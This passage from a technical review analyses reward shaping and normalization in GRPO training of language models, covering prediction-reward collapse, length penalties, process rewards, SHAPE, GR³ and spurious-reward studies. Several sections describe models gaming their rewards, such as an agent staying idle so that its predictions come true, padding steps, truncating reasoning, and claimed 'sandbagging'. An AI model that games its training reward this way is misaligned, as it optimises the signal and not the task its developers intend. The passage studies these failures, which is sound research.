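The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the invariance theorem does not apply. As Wang notes, the potential scores the policy's own predictions, so it changes with the policy. The final potential also remains in the total. The code also normalized the separate rewards of up to 200 steps from the four attempts, instead of each attempt's small total. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9, whereas normalizing four totals would have limited them to 1.73.

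With this reward, the 4B model's success rate first rose to 34%, then fell to zero by update 85. In the end its predictions were always correct, and every attempt lasted the full 50 steps. A collapsed 1.7B model visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy one. Because it did almost nothing new, its next observation was easy to predict. Wang compares this to the philosophical puzzle of why an agent that tries to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

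The table shows the 4B model's success rate, averaged over the last six checks of each run:

| Prediction reward | Division by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% |
| λ = 0.01 | Yes | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.03 | Yes | 0.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | Yes | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.1, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | Yes | 39.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 52.6% |

The collapse was equally severe at all three coefficients, as the algebra predicts. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which the normalization could enlarge in the same way. But the baseline agents received this penalty too and did not collapse, so the penalty alone does not explain the collapse. Removing either the prediction reward or the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, so both were necessary for it in this setting.

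When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of similar spread, success fell to 23.4% but never settled at zero. Noise can disrupt learning, but the agent needs some control over the reward to settle into a behaviour that earns it. PPO, which has a critic and no group statistics, did not collapse, and nor did a group method that subtracts the mean of the other attempts without dividing. A method that grouped similar steps and kept the division did collapse.

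The collapsed model did not recover within 50 updates after the division was removed. All attempts now failed, so the base reward gave no direction, and the predictions were always correct, so the prediction reward hardly varied. As with the simulated robot that kept doing the splits, the rewards at the end of training no longer show what caused the behaviour.

Most of these arms are single runs, and each average has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, not counting variation between seeds. The data are therefore too noisy to separate 51.6% from 49.5%, or to show that the prediction reward is exactly neutral without the division. The collapse is much too large to be noise of this kind, and it occurred in eleven runs across models, coefficients and group sizes. It also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% and removing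 the division restored it to 59.4%. Some of the registered predictions failed, including that the largest model would collapse last, which suggests that the study explains the cause of the collapse better than its timing.

### Placebos for a training signal

Wang also used the same predictions in an auxiliary loss. A separate supervised update trained the model to reproduce the correct prediction for each step, so the signal did not enter the advantages. With the first random seed, this raised the 4B model's success rate on 140 test games from 42.9% to 68.6%. One possible explanation is that learning to predict its surroundings made the agent better at acting in them.

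The placebo arms contradict this. They kept the extra update but replaced the correct predictions with text that carried no useful information:

| Target of the extra update | Success, first seed |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 68.6% |
| Correct predictions shuffled between steps | 81.4% |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |
| No target, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% |

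The three placebos averaged 78.8%, about 10 points more than the correct predictions. With a second seed, shuffled predictions reached 67.9% and correct ones 57.9%. Wang concludes that the benefit came from the extra update, which may have acted as regularization, and that the content of the predictions did not help. Comparing training with and without the auxiliary loss could not have shown this, because it changes both the content and the update.

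It is less certain how the placebos rank against correct predictions. Wang treats only gaps of at least 25 points with non-overlapping intervals as firm, and these gaps are smaller. With a third seed, correct predictions gave 52.1%, only slightly above that seed's baseline of 48.6%. At 8B, two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero and the third reached 85.0%, while the one run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3%. In WebShop, the auxiliary loss helped slightly with one seed and hurt with another. The placebo results undermine the claim that accurate content caused the gain at 4B, but they do not show that random text reliably helps training.

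### Short wrong answers and the choice of filter

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse on math problems. In the main experiment, Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for 40 updates with five answers per question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty that rose with length to 0.3 at 512 characters. The length penalty is an ordinary auxiliary reward with no guarantee of policy invariance.

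Yu varied only which groups the code ignored. The outcome filter ignores a group if its answers are all correct or all wrong. The shaped-score filter ignores a group only if its total rewards are all the same, which is rare because wrong answers usually differ in length. While training was still healthy, the shaped-score filter ignored about 2 of 32 groups per batch, and the outcome filter ignored 16 to 24.

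The model started with an accuracy of about 0.715. The table gives the accuracy after training, with four runs per cell in the first column of results and one run in the others:

| Filter | Length penalty | Longer wrong answers favoured | Correct format favoured | Length penalty, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Shaped score | 0.040 | 0.746 | 0.736 | 0.747 |
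| Outcome | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.738 |

In the collapsed runs, answers shrank to roughly 3 to 18 tokens, and training lowered the total reward, penalty included, that it was supposed to increase. The average total reward was at least 0.715 − 0.3 = 0.415 at the starting accuracy, but a model that is right 4% of the time cannot average more than 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this drop possible because it gives a group of wrong answers that differ only in length the same weight as a group with both right and wrong answers.

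Yu illustrates the difference with a group of failures whose rewards lie between −0.30 and −0.05. When these rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, the advantages span about ±1.4. Without the division, they span about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a group of right and wrong answers.

Yu suggests that the other two shaping rewards were less harmful because a model can exploit them, by lengthening an answer or formatting it properly, and still solve the problem, but it cannot solve the problem in three tokens. This is plausible, but the format reward differed in another way too. Yu describes it as distinguishing only between wrong answers, while the length penalty also applied to correct ones.

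The length penalty therefore created differences in groups where every answer was correct, and the division enlarged those as well. At a starting accuracy of 71.5%, many of the groups that the outcome filter removed probably contained only correct answers. Yu attributes the collapse to all-wrong groups, but the filter also removes all-correct ones, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Training a 7B model with the penalty could help to separate them, because that model already solved 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and Yu counted at most one all-wrong group per batch of 32. Yu expected little pressure towards collapse in that model but did not train it with the penalty. If it collapsed anyway, all-correct groups would be enough to cause the problem.

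The main contrast is well supported, since the standard deviation was only 0.005 across the four runs with the outcome filter and 0.008 across those with the shaped-score filter. It also appeared in single runs on harder mathematics problems, where both the 1.5B and the 7B model fell to zero without the outcome filter. Without the division, the 7B model scored between 0.639 and 0.675 under all three filters. In another single-run comparison, Yu changed only the filter setting in an existing DAPO trainer. Accuracy was 0.763 with the outcome filter and 0.160 with the shaped score, and the software gave no warning.

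### The case for keeping the division

Both studies are single-author preprints on Qwen models of at most 8 billion parameters. Yu's study is the closest to a replication of Wang's, since it uses a different task and a different added reward, but Yu adopts Wang's explanation and tests it on models from the same developer. The coefficient cancels for models of any size, but how much this damages larger models in ordinary training is an open question.

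Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division is useful because it adapts the size of each update to the prompt. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than policy gradient without normalization. In their mathematics experiments, however, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes at 7B. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in a 1B model trained on GSM8K. Four GRPO variants, some with the division and some without, had average accuracies between 0.497 and 0.537 over two seeds.

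These results are compatible with Wang's and Yu's. If only correct answers are rewarded, a group of failures has no reward differences to enlarge, and the division only changes how much weight each group with both correct and incorrect answers gets. Wang accepts the defence when differences within a group reflect success at the task, but argues that it fails when most of them come from an unrelated shaping term.

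*GDPO* (2026) presents a more direct objection to removing the division. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format, and averaged five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model did not learn the format at all. Separate normalization worked best here, but it did badly in Wang's agents, whose success rates were 27.9% and 32.1% with two seeds, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without the prediction reward. The purpose of the added reward may explain the difference. The designers wanted the format for its own sake, so normalization helped by strengthening the reward for it. Accurate predictions were only a means to completing household tasks, and the agent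 could make them without completing any.

The same distinction matters for dense rewards, which score intermediate steps so that a model can learn even from groups in which every attempt fails. *Tev* argues that its progress reward is safe because it measures exact progress towards the task's true goal state, but few tasks allow this. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), where 89% of groups had identical outcomes, a 1.5B model gained 0.026 in accuracy from outcome rewards alone but lost 0.017 with a dense reward added. The difference of 0.043 comes from only three seeds, one of which showed no difference. The model did not collapse with the dense reward, but it did not benefit either, and the paper suggests that progress was hard to estimate on problems the model almost never solved.

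## Experiments on process, length and format rewards

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps helped a language model reach it. Process rewards are given for individual steps, often using a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Lightman and co-authors (2023) had people label every step to train such a network, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Later projects replaced the human labels with estimates, made by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting the correct answers. These estimates cost less than human labels but are often worse.

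### Scores, differences and potentials in a four-step solution

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps, and a process reward model gives each step a score of 0.9. The estimated chance of a correct answer starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and finally 1. A designer could reward the steps with their scores, with the change in the chance of success, or with a potential-based term that uses this chance as the potential. The last column of the table shows the total if the model also restates earlier results four times before the last step:

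| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total | Total with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score per step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Change in chance of success | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Potential-based (γ = 1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The restatements are correct, so each earns another 0.9 under the step scores, but they earn nothing under the other two rewards because they make no progress toward the answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, the four-step solution earns 4.6 with step scores, while eight valid but useless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 7.2.

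Rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success differs from potential-based shaping only at the last step, where the potential must return to 0. If the final estimate is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, keeping that estimate instead of resetting it to 0 just doubles the reward for being correct. But a learned model might give a persuasive wrong answer a final estimate of 0.9. If the initial estimate was 0.2, that answer would earn 0.7 from the changes, almost as much as the correct one. The potential-based term would total −0.2 for both answers.

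In *Stop Summation* (2025), Jie Cheng and co-authors proposed using the lowest step score instead of the sum. In this example, the result is 0.9 with or without padding. However, each extra step could bring the lowest score down, so this rule may encourage a model to leave steps out.

These totals matter only if training credits a step with later rewards. Some methods update each step using only its own reward, so padding cannot add to the credit for earlier steps. The risk with these methods is that a step may earn a good immediate reward but not help reach a solution.

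### Scoring each step of a formal proof

In theorem proving, a program can check the steps, so training doesn't need a learned judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trained language models to write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that checks each command (called a tactic) and reports errors. If the whole proof passed, every tactic scored 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones scored −0.1. Kim and Yun subtracted the group's success rate from each score and added the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

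They trained two 7B provers on 10,000 samples, with only the reward for a complete proof, only the tactic scores, or both. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
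| Complete proof | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactic scores | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

In every column, using both rewards did at least as well as using either one alone, but it beat the complete-proof reward by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Average proof length stayed about the same in all arms, so the models did not pad their proofs. One likely reason is that each tactic received only its own score. Kim and Yun also tried crediting tactics with later scores, which made training less stable and lowered the 59.2% to 57.5%. Another likely reason is that extra tactics in a failed proof only bring more negative scores. Lean also had 15 seconds to check each proof, and a proof that took longer counted as a failure, which was in effect a length penalty in all three arms. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, perhaps because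 they led the models to write shorter proofs.

Kim and Yun call their scores a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping, but they don't claim that the policy-invariance guarantee applies. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the same tactic at the same point in a proof scores 1 or −0.05 depending on what the model writes later. Before the success rate is subtracted, successful proofs of 5 and 10 tactics have total scores of 5 and 10, whereas a true potential would give both the same total.

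They define the potential as the chance that the model will complete the proof, and they say this chance rises with every tactic that Lean accepts. One of their failed proofs shows why this is unrealistic. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model applied the given equation to nine pairs of small numbers, then called an automatic procedure that couldn't handle the problem. Lean accepted the nine useless steps, so these steps received only the milder penalty.

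### SHAPE and its length-dependent discount

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, reward changes in the chance of success on mathematics problems. They cut each solution into 8 or 16 segments. At each boundary, they make the model answer almost immediately, within about 16 tokens, and use the share of correct answers over several tries as the potential Φ. The advantage of a segment is

R + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(next boundary) − Φ(current boundary)]

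where R is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If a segment raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.8, the bracket is 0.30 for a very short segment and 0.22 for a long one.

The bracket has the potential-based form, but it doesn't meet the conditions for policy invariance:

- **Discount.** The reward for a correct answer is not discounted, so γₖ should always be 1. The shortfall, (1 − γₖ) × Φ(next boundary), is a length penalty that grows with the chance of success. A discount that varied with length could be safe, but only if the same factors also discounted the reward for the answer.
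- **Terminal value.** The last potential is not set to 0. This does little harm if it matches the correctness of the answer, since it then only adds to the reward for being correct.
- **Policy dependence.** Φ comes from the current model, which is safe within each update but not for comparing models by their shaped rewards.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the varying discount changes the optimal policy, and they want this because the original reward doesn't account for the length of answers. They instead offer a weaker guarantee that the total reward of any correct solution exceeds that of any wrong one. However, their total counts R once for every segment, while training updates each segment with its own advantage and never uses this total. The guarantee also compares only individual solutions, so it doesn't stop training from favouring a policy that is slightly less accurate but much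 briefer.

They compared SHAPE with GRPO and with MRT, a method by Qu and co-authors (2025) that rewards progress but has no length term. The table gives average accuracy and answer length on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
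| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE gave the most accurate and the shortest answers with all three base models. But MRT alone achieved 60% to 76% of SHAPE's reduction in length, so the length-dependent discount can't be the main reason SHAPE's answers were shorter than GRPO's. With a fixed discount of 0.9, SHAPE used 6,955 tokens on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 8,772 for GRPO and 6,164 for the full method.

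Some of the saved tokens were not reasoning. On hard problems, the distribution of the GRPO model's answer lengths had a spike near the limit of 32,768 tokens, which Ai and colleagues attribute to repetitive loops and incoherent text. If 5% of answers ran to the limit, they would contribute about 1,600 tokens to the average length. MRT reduced the spike and SHAPE largely eliminated it.

Ai and colleagues also argue that MRT rewards "sandbagging", where a model deliberately gets into difficulty to earn a bonus for recovering. In their experiment, drops in Φ between segments became erratic late in MRT training but declined steadily with SHAPE. They give MRT's bonus for a segment as R − Φ(current boundary), but this formula does not support their explanation. Φ(current boundary) is already fixed when the segment begins, so on average it doesn't affect which segments the updates reinforce. Training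 would reinforce getting into difficulty only if it also credited the earlier segment with the later bonus.

Lowering the minimum discount to 0.7 made the length penalty stronger. Answers on AIME 2024 shrank by a further 26%, and performance collapsed. Ai and colleagues think the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty. They call the collapse mathematically inevitable, because with a discount below 0.875 a step that raises Φ from 7/8 to 1 can earn a negative reward. A minimum discount of 0.8 is also below this threshold, yet it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.8 points.

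### Adding or multiplying a length term

A designer who wants shorter answers can also reward brevity directly. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared adding a length term to the task reward with multiplying the reward by one. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With their setting for mathematics, α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. If the length term is added instead of multiplied, a short wrong answer earns more than a long wrong one, so the model can gain reward without solving anything. In their comparison, answers quickly became shorter and task reward fell with the additive term at every weight they tried, while task reward kept rising with the multiplicative term.

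Li and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, multiplication is equivalent to an additive penalty on correct answers only, so multiplication itself is not essential. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the highest reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, GR³ therefore learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the same groups that Yu's outcome filter keeps. If the additive runs had no such filter, groups with only wrong answers could explain much of their decline.

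The main mathematics experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

Li and colleagues call their method lossless, which describes their results, but the reward does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved. Suppose a model can answer at twice the group's average length and be right 80% of the time, or at the average length and be right 65% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.48 and 0.49, so the less accurate option earns more. In the experiments, accuracy rose in mathematics, but on one of two coding benchmarks the 7B model scored 41.6 with GR³ and 42.4 with GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that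 shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. If so, the length term helped within a limited training run, even though the policy that maximises the reward may be less accurate.

Restricting the penalty to correct answers is not always enough. Li and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model with a term from Arora and Zanette (2025), which penalises only correct answers but measures their length in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 100 and 102 tokens. Each is one standard deviation from the average, so the extra 2 tokens increase the penalty as much as an extra 10,000 would if the answers had 5,000 and 15,000 tokens. The term therefore pushes the model very strongly to shorten its answers by a few tokens on easy problems, where answers tend to have similar lengths.

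With the stronger of two weights, accuracy on MATH500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, while accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems was about the same as GRPO's. When Li and colleagues asked this model to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it saved tokens by leaving out the calculation. It wrote one garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. This result bears on whether groups of correct answers can cause such damage, which Yu's study left open. The penalty never applied to wrong answers, so the pressure to shorten answers must have come from groups that contained correct ones.

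In chat training, the task reward can make answers longer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with a learned reward model and found that GRPO roughly doubled the length of their answers, even though the reward had no length term. The 4B model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval, which does. With GR³, the model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard and 44.1 on AlpacaEval, and its answers were only slightly longer than before training.

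The setting for chat was α = 0.00133, at which doubling an answer's length from the group average lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. The effect on length was still large, perhaps because the reward model gave the answers in a group nearly equal scores and normalization then enlarged the small differences between them.

A format reward usually comes from a simple rule, such as a text-pattern check that the answer has the required layout. Unlike a step score, it is given only once, however long the answer is. Yu points out that it also conflicts less with the task than a length penalty does. Adding it to the task reward can therefore be useful, because the model can learn the format before it can solve the task. If the format term only multiplied the reward for a correct answer, a model that never answered correctly would get no signal about format.

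### Faster learning or a different solution

Researchers disagree about whether dense rewards mainly speed up learning or lead to different solutions. Ai and colleagues present standard potential-based shaping as a way to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Accuracy curves alone can't distinguish the two effects, because a higher score at the end of a short run could mean that the model learned faster or that it was learning a different policy. In Kim and Yun's runs, training on complete proofs alone levelled off at a lower reward than training on both signals. This looks like more than a delay, though it doesn't prove that the runs had different end points.

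Comparing what trained models do in identical situations is more informative. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, did this with a task small enough to solve exactly. A model has to guess a hidden target, and can first consult tools that give unreliable evidence at a cost. Wu and colleagues trained small models with three kinds of reward, with five seeds each, and compared the models' choices with those of known strategies in situations where those strategies differ.

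Two of these strategies are full planning, which is optimal for the task, and a rule that looks only one step ahead. Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of being right and the other 20%, and a test is correct 75% of the time. One result against the first answer changes the odds from 4:1 to 4:3, so the first answer is still the better guess. Since a single test can't change the guess, the one-step rule guesses without testing. Two results against the first answer would change the odds to 4:9, making the second answer the better guess. Testing twice therefore raises the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 86%, and a planner tests if the penalty for testing is small enough.

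Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like the planner, while models rewarded for the immediate progress of each step behaved most like the one-step rule. A third group, trained with a potential-based process reward with small changes that kept the same actions optimal, also behaved like the planner. So a dense reward can lead to a different solution, but it doesn't have to if it preserves the ranking of actions by final outcome.

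Wu and colleagues then kept the step scores fixed and varied only how much credit an action received for later progress. With no credit for later steps, the one-step rule's actions were best. With full credit, the expected total equalled the expected outcome apart from a constant, so the planner's actions were best. As the discount factor on later progress rose from 0 to 1, the trained models shifted from the one-step rule to the planner's strategy, with the crossover between 0.5 and 0.7. Above about 0.95, the reward no longer favoured a wrong action in any test situation, and the models' behaviour hardly changed.

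Wu and colleagues also found the contrast between outcome and one-step rewards in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, when they described the tools in ordinary language, and it persisted when they reworded the descriptions. They did not run the potential-based control on this model, and they still gave it the reliability of every tool and a fixed list of actions.

Like the one-step condition, SHAPE credits each segment only with its own change in potential, which here is the chance of a correct answer if the model has to stop now. A segment that sets up a long argument but doesn't yet help with the answer gets no credit from this term. Each segment's advantage also includes the reward for the final answer, which works against this bias. One could test whether SHAPE changed how the models reason, or only how fast they learned, by giving SHAPE and GRPO checkpoints of equal accuracy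 the same half-finished solutions and comparing how they continue.

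## Experiments in which the reward does not explain the behaviour

A behaviour that becomes more common while a model trains on the base reward may have little to do with what that reward measures. Some models have improved at mathematics when trained on random rewards. Changing one line of the training prompt has made models trained on the same reward behave very differently afterwards. Answers can grow longer because of how the loss averages over tokens, even if the reward does not depend on length.

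### Mathematics scores that rose under random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 instead of 0. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the model started at 49.4%:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
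|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues took the wrong answers they rewarded from the model's own most common answers. They suggest that many were close to the truth, so the reward still favoured largely correct reasoning. The random reward is a cleaner test because, like the placebo arms in Wang's study of prediction rewards, it keeps the training procedure but carries no information. The gain of 21.4 points therefore can't have come from the reward indicating which answers were right.

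The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards, though OLMo models improved when rewarded for correct answers.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a higher score after training on correct answers doesn't show that the model learned from their correctness. Correctness may still have contributed, since the correct reward gave the largest gain.

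### A habit the model already had

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a behaviour they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under the random reward, the share of answers with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%.

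If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, half the gain. This estimate is rough because the problems on which the model switched to code may differ from the others.

To test whether code reasoning caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained models begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python:

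| Model | Ordinary prompt | Forced to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

A single sentence raised the first model's score by 15 points without any training. The same habit hurt the other two models, which helps explain why a reward that strengthens existing habits would not help every model.

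In another test, Shao and colleagues gave no reward to any answer containing the word "python". The reward for boxed answers then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. They mention less repetition as another useful habit that training might strengthen.

### Whether clipping favours common habits

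A random reward should have no average effect on a model's habits. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so training is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, whatever the answer contains. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping breaks this balance.

GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule. When the code makes several updates on one batch of answers, it compares each token's new probability with its old one. The loss stops pushing the probability up after a 20% rise if the advantage is positive, and stops pushing it down after a 20% fall if the advantage is negative. These limits are 0.012 and 0.008 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and 1.08 and 0.72 for a token with a probability of 0.9. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can limit decreases in the second token's probability but not increases. Over many updates, this could strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

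When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the random reward no longer produced a reliable gain within 650 updates. But these runs varied greatly between seeds, and some improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and hyperparameters and found nearly the opposite. Performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

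This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes. Under a random reward, the unclipped part points in random directions and largely cancels, whereas a small push in a constant direction accumulates. If the whole correction pointed one way, its sum would match that of noise 17 times its size after about 300 independent samples (17²), and one batch in these experiments contained 2,048 answers. The ratio therefore doesn't rule out a clipping bias, but the runs that improved without clipping show that a model can gain without one.

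Chen and colleagues found that clipping affects the spread of the model's answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so a fall in entropy is not enough to explain the gains either.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models because these models give fewer wrong answers. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct answers' rewards, measured from the group mean, add up to 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. If coin tosses decide the rewards instead, they calculate that this total falls by 3 on average. With 8 correct answers, the total and the average loss are both 4.

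In each case, the average loss equals the entire useful signal, so correct answers get no net reinforcement however strong the model is. The calculation explains why a strong model's scores fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they would rise.

### Test questions the model may have seen

Another explanation is contamination. If a model saw the test questions and answers in pretraining, later training might just make it recall them more often. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

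Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, fit this account. On the 2024 problems, the random reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data cutoff, the correct reward clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why the model scored only 49.4% at first if it had memorized the answers. The paper argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorization shortcuts already in the model.

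The low starting score may also reflect how researchers ran the test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official releases and standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that irrelevant placeholder text sometimes greatly improved the untrained model's score. A model this sensitive to its prompt could gain many points just by learning to answer in a suitable way.

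Chen and colleagues argue that contamination is not the cause, because a distilled Llama model also improved under random rewards while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in that Llama model's base model and teacher, so its improvement can't rule contamination out. The smaller Qwen model's failure to improve suggests only that contamination is not enough by itself.

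### The same answers and rewards given to two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid known test questions. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, whose developers publish saved versions from throughout its training. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which uses more curated and task-focused text.

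Mao and colleagues generated answers with each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers and rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs of 500 updates:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
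| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Both checkpoints received the same wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so the number of such answers can't explain the difference, which must come from the models themselves.

The best runs exaggerate the gains, however. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% contributes 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean gain, so the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the experiment was designed to keep out of training. The means are therefore the fairer measure, but they were also unstable. In ordinary training with random rewards, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints and exceeded 10 points at only three.

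Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, starting from a checkpoint with 20.5% accuracy. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every measurement. The instruction seems to have elicited mathematical behaviour that random rewards could then strengthen.

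Memorized test answers can't fully explain these gains, because the problems were newly generated. Familiarity with the type of problem could still explain them, and the task-focused text used in mid-training may have increased that familiarity.

The dispute over the mechanism remains open. Shao and colleagues called clipping a hypothesis in 2025, but the February 2026 revision of their paper presents it as the explanation, despite contrary results from Chen and colleagues' runs. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control, which helps with attribution whoever is right about the mechanism. If a behaviour increases as much under a random reward as under the base reward, the content of the base reward isn't needed to explain the increase.

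### The same reward with a different prompt

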